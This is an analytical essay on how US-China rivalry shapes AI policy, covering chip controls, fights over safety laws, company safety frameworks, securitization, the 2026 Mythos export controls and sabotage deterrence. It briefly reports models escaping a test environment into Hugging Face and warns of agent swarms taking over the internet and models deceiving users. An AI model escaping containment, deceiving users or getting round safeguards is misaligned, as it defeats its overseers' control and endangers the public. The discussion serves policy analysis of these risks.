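| US block on H20 sales, April 2025 | Keep chips out of Chinese supercomputers | Little apparent | Fairly strong: it followed R1 and a rush of Chinese orders |
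| China's domestic chip rules, 2025 | Security of supply | Customers for Huawei and other chipmakers | Moderate: they outlasted the easing of US controls |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Win a race for technological dominance | Laboratories' long-standing wish for computing power | Weak |
| US approval of H200 sales, December 2025 | Keep China dependent on US chips | Nvidia's sales, revenue for the government | Weak |
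| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Stop China from using restricted chips abroad | The Nvidia scandal, divisions in the cabinet | Strong for its content, weak for its timing |

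## Has fear of falling behind weakened safety rules?

Opponents of AI safety rules have cited China in most of the big American fights over those rules since 2024. That doesn't prove the argument worked, since companies and politicians may have opposed the rules for other reasons. The order of events, the reasons officials gave at the time, and the times the argument failed all help show when it made a difference.

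### California's safety bill

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause mass casualties or very large damage, keep the means to shut them down, and let in outside auditors. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators. According to Transformer, the site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

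The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected in his veto message that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also mentioned that California was home to most of the world's leading AI companies. That suggests he feared driving business away, but China was not his stated reason.

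A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York followed with a similar law. The campaign against SB 1047 may have helped narrow what California required, but it did not keep the state from regulating frontier AI.

### Biden's order and the Action Plan

President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His adviser David Sacks said R1 proved that Trump had been right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same."

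R1 cannot have caused the revocation, because Republicans had promised it in their July 2024 platform, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Sacks was defending a decision his party had made for other reasons. The comparison with China was also weak, since Beijing already had binding rules for generative AI when Biden signed his order. The practical loss was smaller than the dispute suggested, because the Commerce Department had never finished the regulation that would have made the reports routine.

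In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centers faster, and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. It also discouraged U.S. states from regulating AI. But it called for federal tests of frontier models for national security risks, research into how models work, and tighter screening of synthetic DNA orders. The plan was more favorable to precautions that officials could present as protection against an enemy.

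### Overriding the states

The attempt to override state AI laws is a better test, because Congress voted on it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), an article by a law professor at Peking University, notes that supporters warned of losing the AI arms race to China without the ban. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians had all opposed it, and the China argument had almost no influence against their opposition.

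Trump tried again in November 2025, writing that China would easily catch up unless the United States had a single federal standard. Congress declined to add one to the annual defense bill. In December he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money. An order cannot repeal a state law, but a lawsuit or the loss of funds can make a legislature hesitate.

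Companies would have reason to oppose fifty different sets of state rules even if China had no AI industry. Some have since found another way to avoid that inconsistency, which is to support state laws that match. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an Illinois bill resembling the laws in California and New York. Chris Lehane of OpenAI called the approach "reverse federalism" and said that matching laws in a few big states would amount to a national standard. A year earlier, OpenAI had told the White House that state rules threatened America's lead. Its support for matching state laws suggests that it objected more to the inconsistency than to the rules themselves.

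### The September 2026 argument over slowing down

By the summer of 2026, some of the people building frontier AI were asking for its development to be slowed. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to help control the pace at which AI research is automated, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

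Four days later Anthropic's chief executive published an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI's abilities. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he thought that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as the one in the Hugging Face incident, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan had three steps:

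- Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

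Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while preserving American companies' lead over China, Reuters reported, as quoted in Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reports in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) that he also wanted tighter restrictions on chips, model theft, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

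That limit leaves little room to slow down. Axios cited a Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. If the United States slowed to half speed while China continued at full speed, China would catch up after 16 months. The United States would have made eight months of progress in that time, so its models would be eight months later than they would otherwise have been. A different pace would change the date, but the United States still couldn't delay its models by more than eight months without falling behind. Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability. With an eight-month lead, he could get that only if China slowed down too, whether by agreement, for lack of chips, or because Chinese companies had fewer American advances to copy.

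Trump rejected the idea the next day. In *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, Superville and Tang (2026) quote him in Ireland blaming the warnings on "negative forces" and saying the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He allowed for some guardrails but named none. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that Congress would not lead on AI safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but called losing the lead to China a national security threat. Leavy (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the online magazine UnHerd.

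David Sacks, by then out of government, objected for a different reason. He said OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they really thought their models were dangerous, and that giving up some performance for reliability would be good business. If he is right, the companies can be careful without protection from Chinese competition. But that is hard to reconcile with his earlier position, since he assumed that precautions put American companies at a disadvantage when he defended revoking Biden's order.

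China responded on September 14, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper the global governance of AI. Chen's article, in the state newspaper Global Times, also quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who objected to using AI governance to lock in an existing advantage. The objection obviously serves China's interests, but it exposes a weakness in Amodei's third step. His plan asks China to join a slowdown that keeps it in second place while the United States further restricts Chinese access to chips. China has a reason to refuse those terms, even though they might be what makes a slowdown acceptable in Washington.

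On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

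The China argument helped keep the response voluntary that month, though nobody repealed a safety rule. It influenced both supporters and opponents of a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called in November for legislation that would require risk assessments and audits and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still ruled out stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

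### What China requires

China regulates AI companies more heavily than the US federal government does, though much of what it regulates is speech. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a service that can influence opinion. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

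A national standard that took effect in November 2025 describes the tests. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of the answers sampled must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of the questions it should answer. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it. Subversion and threats to national unity come high on the list of risks, which also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial abuses, but a model could pass every test and still help somebody attack a power grid.

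The clearest loosening came early, between the April 2023 draft of China's rules and the final version three months later. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version asked them only to take effective measures to improve its accuracy, exempted systems that they did not offer to the public, and added language about encouraging innovation. ChatGPT had appeared a few months before the draft and Chinese companies were well behind, so fear of falling further behind probably contributed. Companies and legal scholars had also complained that nobody could comply with the draft.

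Since then, China's binding rules have mostly tightened. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks. But the government has put off a general AI law that was in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. It also has few enforceable rules on the dangers that worry Amodei most. A safety framework revised in September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with biological and chemical weapons, but it is only guidance.

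American rhetoric may have made it harder to argue for stricter AI rules in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research institute New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for guardrails. This is a second-hand remark by one unnamed person, and China published the stricter version of its safety framework only two months later. Still, the remark suggests that race pressure might weaken the officials and advisers inside a government who favor caution, without producing a change that outsiders could date.

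### Europe, Britain and Asia

The European Union has gone furthest in delaying rules it had already passed. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on AI used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit and policing, and most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in many cases until December 2027. Axios reported in May 2026 that the European Parliament had agreed to weaken and delay the rules.

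The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. It also wanted to cut costs for European businesses, following a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. Fear of falling behind was therefore part of the reason, but it was mostly fear of economic decline. The delay also left in place the Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, so it is poor evidence that Europe gave up safety margins for those models.

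Some of the pressure on Europe came from the United States, its ally. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. Abiri writes that the Trump administration pressed allies to follow its example. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and contained too little about national security.

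Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech, and presented the change as a way to support economic growth. The institute has kept testing frontier models, so the renaming itself did little to weaken oversight. The delay of a promised law that would bind the companies building those models matters more. The Guardian reported that ministers were holding back the law partly to stay aligned with Washington.

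Japan came closest to giving fear of falling behind as a reason. The government's summary of its 2025 AI law opened by saying that Japan was behind in developing and using AI. The law promotes research, asks companies to cooperate and sets no penalties. South Korea passed a stricter law, which took effect in January 2026, but the science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year so that companies could adjust. The South Korean government also wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers. Neither country named China's frontier models as the reason for its restraint, and both were writing new rules rather than weakening existing ones.

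### When a competitor has no safeguards

The leading companies' own policies allow for weaker safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the protections a dangerous model needs before the company will release it. Under the April 2025 version, if another developer releases such a model without comparable protections, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require." It would first have to confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the other developer's.

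Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. It says the company's adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols."

Anthropic's older policy had a footnote with a clause much like OpenAI's. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. It now promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it is in the lead and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

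The reasoning behind these clauses works for some dangers and fails for others. If anyone can already download a Chinese model that explains how to make a nerve agent, an American company prevents little by making its own model refuse. The reasoning fails for loss of control, because each badly controlled system is a new source of danger. If one such system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, adding a second, independent system with the same risk raises the chance to 19 percent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out lowering safeguards in that case, if the company judges the risk correctly while under pressure to release.

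None of the clauses distinguishes between domestic and foreign competitors, so a careless foreign laboratory could lead US companies to lower their safeguards without any official in either country making a decision. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's limits how far it can lower them, but it also means that the least careful company influences how much protection everyone else thinks is necessary.

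### How much speed does safety cost?

Scott Alexander, an American blogger, estimated the cost of safety rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, using the laws in California and New York as examples. He started with testing. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that test models for dangerous abilities, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He estimated that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about a thousandth to that cost.

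People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He added another 1 percent for outside audits and devices that report where chips are, which are likely to be demanded next. If the United States has ten times China's computing power, a 2 percent increase in training costs reduces the effective advantage to 9.8 times.

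Alexander also reckoned that a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years. If equal proportions of computing power are worth equal amounts of time, his figures can be turned into days and months:

time lost = log₁₀(old advantage ÷ new advantage) × 1 to 2 years

| Change, starting from a tenfold advantage | Advantage afterward | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
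| Rules that add 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Ten separate rules that each add 10% | 3.9 times | 5 to 10 months |
| Selling advanced chips to China | about 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

In the last row, Alexander's estimate of what large chip sales would do comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. He points out that David Sacks cited the race as a reason to oppose safety rules while helping to loosen the chip controls, which affected the race far more. He also thinks safety rules might help the United States, because SB 53 makes companies explain how they protect their models from theft, and location devices would make chips harder to smuggle.

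This is a strong answer to the claim that laws like SB 53 could make the United States lose the race. It is a weaker answer to concerns about delay, because extra chips cannot always make up for lost time. A company that tests a model for a month before release loses a month of sales, although it can train its next model in the meantime. Alexander makes an exception for rules on how schools, hospitals and businesses use AI, such as a 2024 Colorado law. He thinks these could slow the spread of AI through the economy, the area where China is strongest. By that reasoning, the rules Europe delayed do hurt competitiveness, and SB 1047 and SB 53 were much less of a threat than their opponents said.

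His estimate also leaves out measures that are meant to slow AI down, like Amodei's. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organization Forethought, considers such measures and concludes that pacing might slow the United States little or not at all overall. Parrack thinks the important US advantage is having nine times as much computing power as China, not a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more of the work, that computing power provides more artificial researchers, more experiments at once and more AI workers across the economy. A country could lose some of its lead in time and still have the means to recover it. Parrack discusses ways this could go wrong, such as China pooling its computing power when American companies can't, or export controls failing. The argument is much weaker if the United States sells China the chips.

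Abiri asks whether deregulation would make a country safer even if the rivalry is real. In his account, the case for it rests on three assumptions:

- A burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months.
- Safety rules slow innovation down badly. He answers that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and cites research on environmental regulation that found only small effects on competitiveness.
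- Being ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure. He thinks it would instead expose everyone to cyberattacks and disinformation first, then to biological weapons in more hands, and finally to systems that nobody can control.

The third reply is the most persuasive, because a domestic accident or a stolen model can hurt a country whether or not it is ahead. The first supports both sides. If a lead disappears in about a year, deregulation cannot provide lasting safety, but a country that slows down alone will not stay ahead for long either. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly may also think that a well-timed lead of a few months would be enough. The second reply's comparison with car exhausts is a loose one, because the best AI models change every few months.

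Abiri describes "mutually assured deregulation", in which each country drops its rules because the other might. So far, the evidence fits the United States but not China. The United States revoked an order and fought state laws, citing China as a reason, but China's binding rules have grown stricter since 2023. Some American officials say that China would never accept such burdens, but it already has rules, though mostly about other dangers.

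### What voters say about the trade

Most American voters would not make the trade that Trump and Johnson defend, according to an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a polling firm with mostly progressive clients. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if this meant that China might take the lead. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats and independents, but more of them favored it than opposed it.

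The same firm's survey in March 2025 had found that majorities wanted to keep America's lead in AI and to slow China's progress. So these voters do care about the rivalry, and their mix of views resembles the 2018 survey, in which many people wanted both cooperation and military investment. They were also pessimistic about AI itself. In another of the firm's polls, in February 2026, 70 percent of voters expected AI to change their lives within five years. Of those, 43 percent expected a change for the worse and 25 percent a change for the better. Axios cited a University of Pennsylvania poll in which only 17 percent of Americans thought AI would be good for the country over the next decade.

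When pollsters ask about rules that might make the country lose its lead, respondents have to imagine what that loss would mean. Someone who pictures slower sales for American software companies will answer differently from someone who pictures China controlling the world's most powerful weapons. Support for such rules could also shrink once a party made the China argument in an election. But Trump and Johnson cannot cite these polls as a mandate to accept weaker safeguards, even from Republicans.

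## Has the rivalry turned AI into a national security matter?

Polls matter as long as AI remains an ordinary political question that legislators debate in public and can reopen after an election. Securitization takes AI out of that debate. The standard account of the process is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Someone with authority names a threat to something people value, such as the survival of the state. If an audience of legislators, generals or voters accepts the claim, the government then takes exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that the audience would otherwise have resisted. Naming the threat is called a securitizing move, and it fails if it persuades nobody.

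*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* explains that officials can also securitize an issue without declaring it a threat, simply by handling it as one. AI is easy to treat this way because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, sees this difficulty as a driver of the rivalry.

### A memorandum and a Manhattan Project

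The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, signed on October 24, 2024, treated foreign competition in AI as a threat. Biden warned that unless the government acted with responsible speed, it "risks losing ground to strategic competitors," and that those competitors might soon spend more on AI research than American developers could without help. He told intelligence agencies to look for weak points in the AI supply chain and made attracting skilled foreign researchers a national security priority.

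The other threat was the technology itself. Biden asked the AI Safety Institute, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, to test at least two frontier models before release, if their developers agreed. The institute would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether they could behave harmfully when acting on their own. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, and the Energy Department were to build classified tests for cyber and nuclear dangers. Most of this testing would have made sense even if China had no AI industry.

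Less than a month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave priority to the foreign threat. Its top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) notes. The commission also wanted multiyear government contracts for AI companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies.

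This was an almost pure securitizing move, and it did not persuade Congress to build the program. But Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* observes that Chinese leaders also hear such appeals, and may come to believe that whoever falls behind in AI stays behind for good. A call to race can therefore put pressure on China even if Congress doesn't act on it.

### The American controls of June 2026

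In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The company kept access tightly limited. The Trump administration had spent its first year removing AI rules, but in June it took three steps in less than two weeks.

The first was a June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to be "covered frontier models." Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which officials help choose. Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorize officials to require a license.

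Three days later Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum. The new memorandum directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

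In the third step, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a private letter on June 12 that it needed an export license before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* explains that Fable was a limited version of Mythos that Anthropic had released widely that week. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

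On June 26 the Commerce Department let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the order, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish why officials changed their minds. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

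### China, the technology or the company?

The June 12 letter mentioned China, but China was probably not the main reason for it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds for the letter, a power to control emerging technologies and the risk that the models would reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. But the department reportedly acted after an American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, a flaw that would have worried the government no matter who exploited it.

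The letter's reach supports the same conclusion. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China. This one covered every foreigner in the world. Anthropic had already barred majority-Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, so the letter's main new effect on lawful users was to shut out people from friendly countries and, in practice, Americans as well.

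Some observers suspected the real target was Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic also said the flaws were minor and common to other companies' models. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against this explanation, though Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

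The executive order of June 2 reads mostly as a response to the technology. It names no rival country, and one section directs prosecutors to pursue criminals who use AI to break into computers. NSPM-11 is much more clearly about rivalry. Trump justified faster adoption by saying that America's competitors were deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight, and he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries." The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* treats the memorandum's measures against model theft as protection from China, although the memorandum names no country.

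Competition with China explains the rush to put AI into the armed forces better than it explains the checks on releasing AI models. If China had no AI industry, Mythos could still have helped criminals attack American hospitals, so some check on its release would have been likely.

These checks do not fit the theory of securitization well, because officials hardly tried to persuade an audience. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that the June 2 order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order provides useful scaffolding but should have made the reviews mandatory. Legislation could answer both complaints. Instead, the details of the voluntary framework were still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result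 a de facto licensing system. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the lawsuit that the advocacy group Protect Democracy filed in September for information about the framework.

### China's security state and AI

China's government treated technology as a security matter well before the current rivalry over frontier AI. In 2014 Xi Jinping announced a "holistic" idea of national security that covered culture, the economy and technology as well as defense. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government presented AI as a security matter partly to get local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public to work on it. He traces the security language to old anxieties about technological weakness and the survival of the regime.

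The more recent measures are more clearly connected to the United States. An American move preceded each step in the table, but the order alone does not prove that one caused the other.

| Date | Chinese step | Earlier American move |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Requires permission to export recommendation algorithms | Trump orders TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its US business, the same month |
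| May 2023 | Bars operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the US company Micron | Chip controls, October 2022 |
| Early 2025 | Advises leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States | Canada arrests a Huawei executive at Washington's request, December 2018 |
| July 2025 | Questions Nvidia about the security of its H20 chip | Members of Congress propose that exported chips report their location, May 2025 |
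| January to April 2026 | Reviews, then blocks, Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus | Limits on American investment in Chinese AI take effect, January 2025 |
| September 2026 | State security minister names two American models as cyber risks | Anthropic reveals Mythos, April 2026 |

The link between American actions and Chinese responses is strongest for algorithms and chips. Within weeks of Trump's order, the 2020 rule gave Beijing a veto over the sale of TikTok. When the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia, it cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Lutnick's remarks also contributed. In July 2025 he said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting.

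The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities gave the travel advice because they feared their experts might reveal secrets abroad, or that the United States might detain them and use them as bargaining chips, as they believed it had used the Huawei executive. But she had been arrested more than six years earlier. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 explains the timing better, since China now had researchers whose knowledge a rival would want. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

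Manus's Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. China blocked the purchase because it feared losing Chinese technology. The United States had already limited American investment in Chinese AI because it feared that American money and expertise would strengthen a rival, so both governments were now limiting ties between American investors and Chinese AI.

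### How Beijing reacted to Mythos

In a September 2026 article in the internet regulator's journal, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber abilities. He wrote that some countries and organizations could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

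Chen had reason to worry, because a model that finds flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. It therefore fits the cell of Jervis's table in which attack and defense look alike. When the US government eased its June order, Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to American organizations that defend critical infrastructure, but Chinese operators had no such access. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) also cites reports that the NSA was using an earlier version of Mythos. Beijing could see a program to protect American power stations as preparation to attack Chinese ones.

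Other countries were alarmed too. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that frontier AI could change cyberattack and defense within months. Chen also left out China's own hacking. Days before his article appeared, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group was using Claude to look for unknown software flaws.

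Chen's leading concern, ahead of foreign hackers, was that "hostile forces" would use AI to spread political rumors and stir up confrontation, which he described as a direct threat to China's political system. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, in *2026*, he calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", but he also describes security as the baseline for developing it. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compare American, European and Chinese policy documents and conclude that geopolitical rivalry alone cannot explain why the three govern AI so differently. Chen's article supports that conclusion, because a government that fears for its own rule would want to control chatbots even if it had no foreign rival.

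Chen, who heads a secret police service, also complained that leading AI countries could invoke national security to control technology and monopolize standards. Xi had objected to the stretching of national security in a July speech (Сизов, 2026, *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом*). Scholars at Fudan make a more careful version of the complaint. They call Washington's June 12 letter an escalation of a "securitization trend" and expect that faster military use of AI in one country will push others to catch up. That prediction fits the security dilemma. So far, though, the measure that most closely followed Chen's warning was only a new version of China's nonbinding AI safety framework.

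### What secrecy and state control do to safety

Treating AI as a security matter makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. The NSA's tests are classified, so independent researchers cannot check whether they measure the right things. AI Frontiers argues that a secret military program would also lose the open research and wide collaboration needed to solve hard problems of control. The June 12 letter briefly had a similar effect when it cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from their own company's newest models. Its terms also covered foreign governments' testers, and Conner lists as an open question whether the later framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

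Security agencies may also focus on dangers they already know how to handle. Biden's tests were to cover biological weapons and models acting on their own, while the tests in the June 2026 order cover only cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. It also warns that voluntary reviews will miss models whose developers decline to take part, and that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract hackers.

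NSPM-11 could remove a safeguard altogether. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system their missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from a supplier switching off a system during a battle. But if Anthropic or OpenAI discovered that one of its models was deceiving users, the company would need officials' approval to withdraw it from military service.

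State control also has advantages for safety. Nuclear weapons designs are secret, so a company cannot fully check on its own how much a model could help someone build a bomb, whereas the Energy Department can. Intelligence agencies can help protect laboratories from spies. NSPM-11 offers willing companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, and joint exercises in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Preventing theft helps safety because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards and because, in the formal models, a theft that shrinks the leader's lead gives the leader a reason to be less careful.

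A government can also impose a delay that competitors would not accept from one another. Lutnick's letter, though clumsy, kept Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks, and officials persuaded OpenAI to stagger a release in the same month. Yet the same administration was ordering its armed forces to adopt new models faster. Whether treating AI as a security matter slows it down or speeds it up seems to depend on whether officials are more afraid of the technology or of the rival country.

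### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a rival to attack an American superintelligence project before it is finished, so they reject a new Manhattan Project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a rival's training runs, and finally bomb its data centers. If every state expects this, none gains by bidding for dominance. The three think this standoff already exists and that governments should stabilize it, for example by making the steps of escalation clear to each other and by building data centers far from cities. They also propose keeping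 dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening American chipmaking.

Simple arithmetic shows what the threat requires. Let q be the chance that a rival's project, left alone, would end in domination or disaster, s the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and w the chance that sabotage would start a major war. If the war would be as bad as the outcome it was meant to prevent, sabotage makes sense only when

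w < s × q

When q is 20 percent and s is 50 percent, a government should attack only if it estimates the risk of war to be below 10 percent.

A government's ability to judge q depends on how well it can detect a rival's progress. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), argue that states see too little of each other's progress for the threat of sabotage to work as nuclear deterrence does. AI Frontiers is more optimistic, adding to the usual argument that such large projects are hard to hide the suggestion that intelligence agencies could follow the movements of leading researchers. But American companies now build enormous data centers for ordinary customers, and a satellite photograph does not show which data center is training a system that can improve itself. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a government that hides its tests and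 closes its laboratories to foreigners also hides the evidence that it is not making a bid for dominance.

Sabotage may also achieve little, which lowers s, because engineers can keep copies of a model in several places and restart training. An attack can even strengthen the program it was meant to stop. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that after Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein committed far more resources to a secret weapons program.

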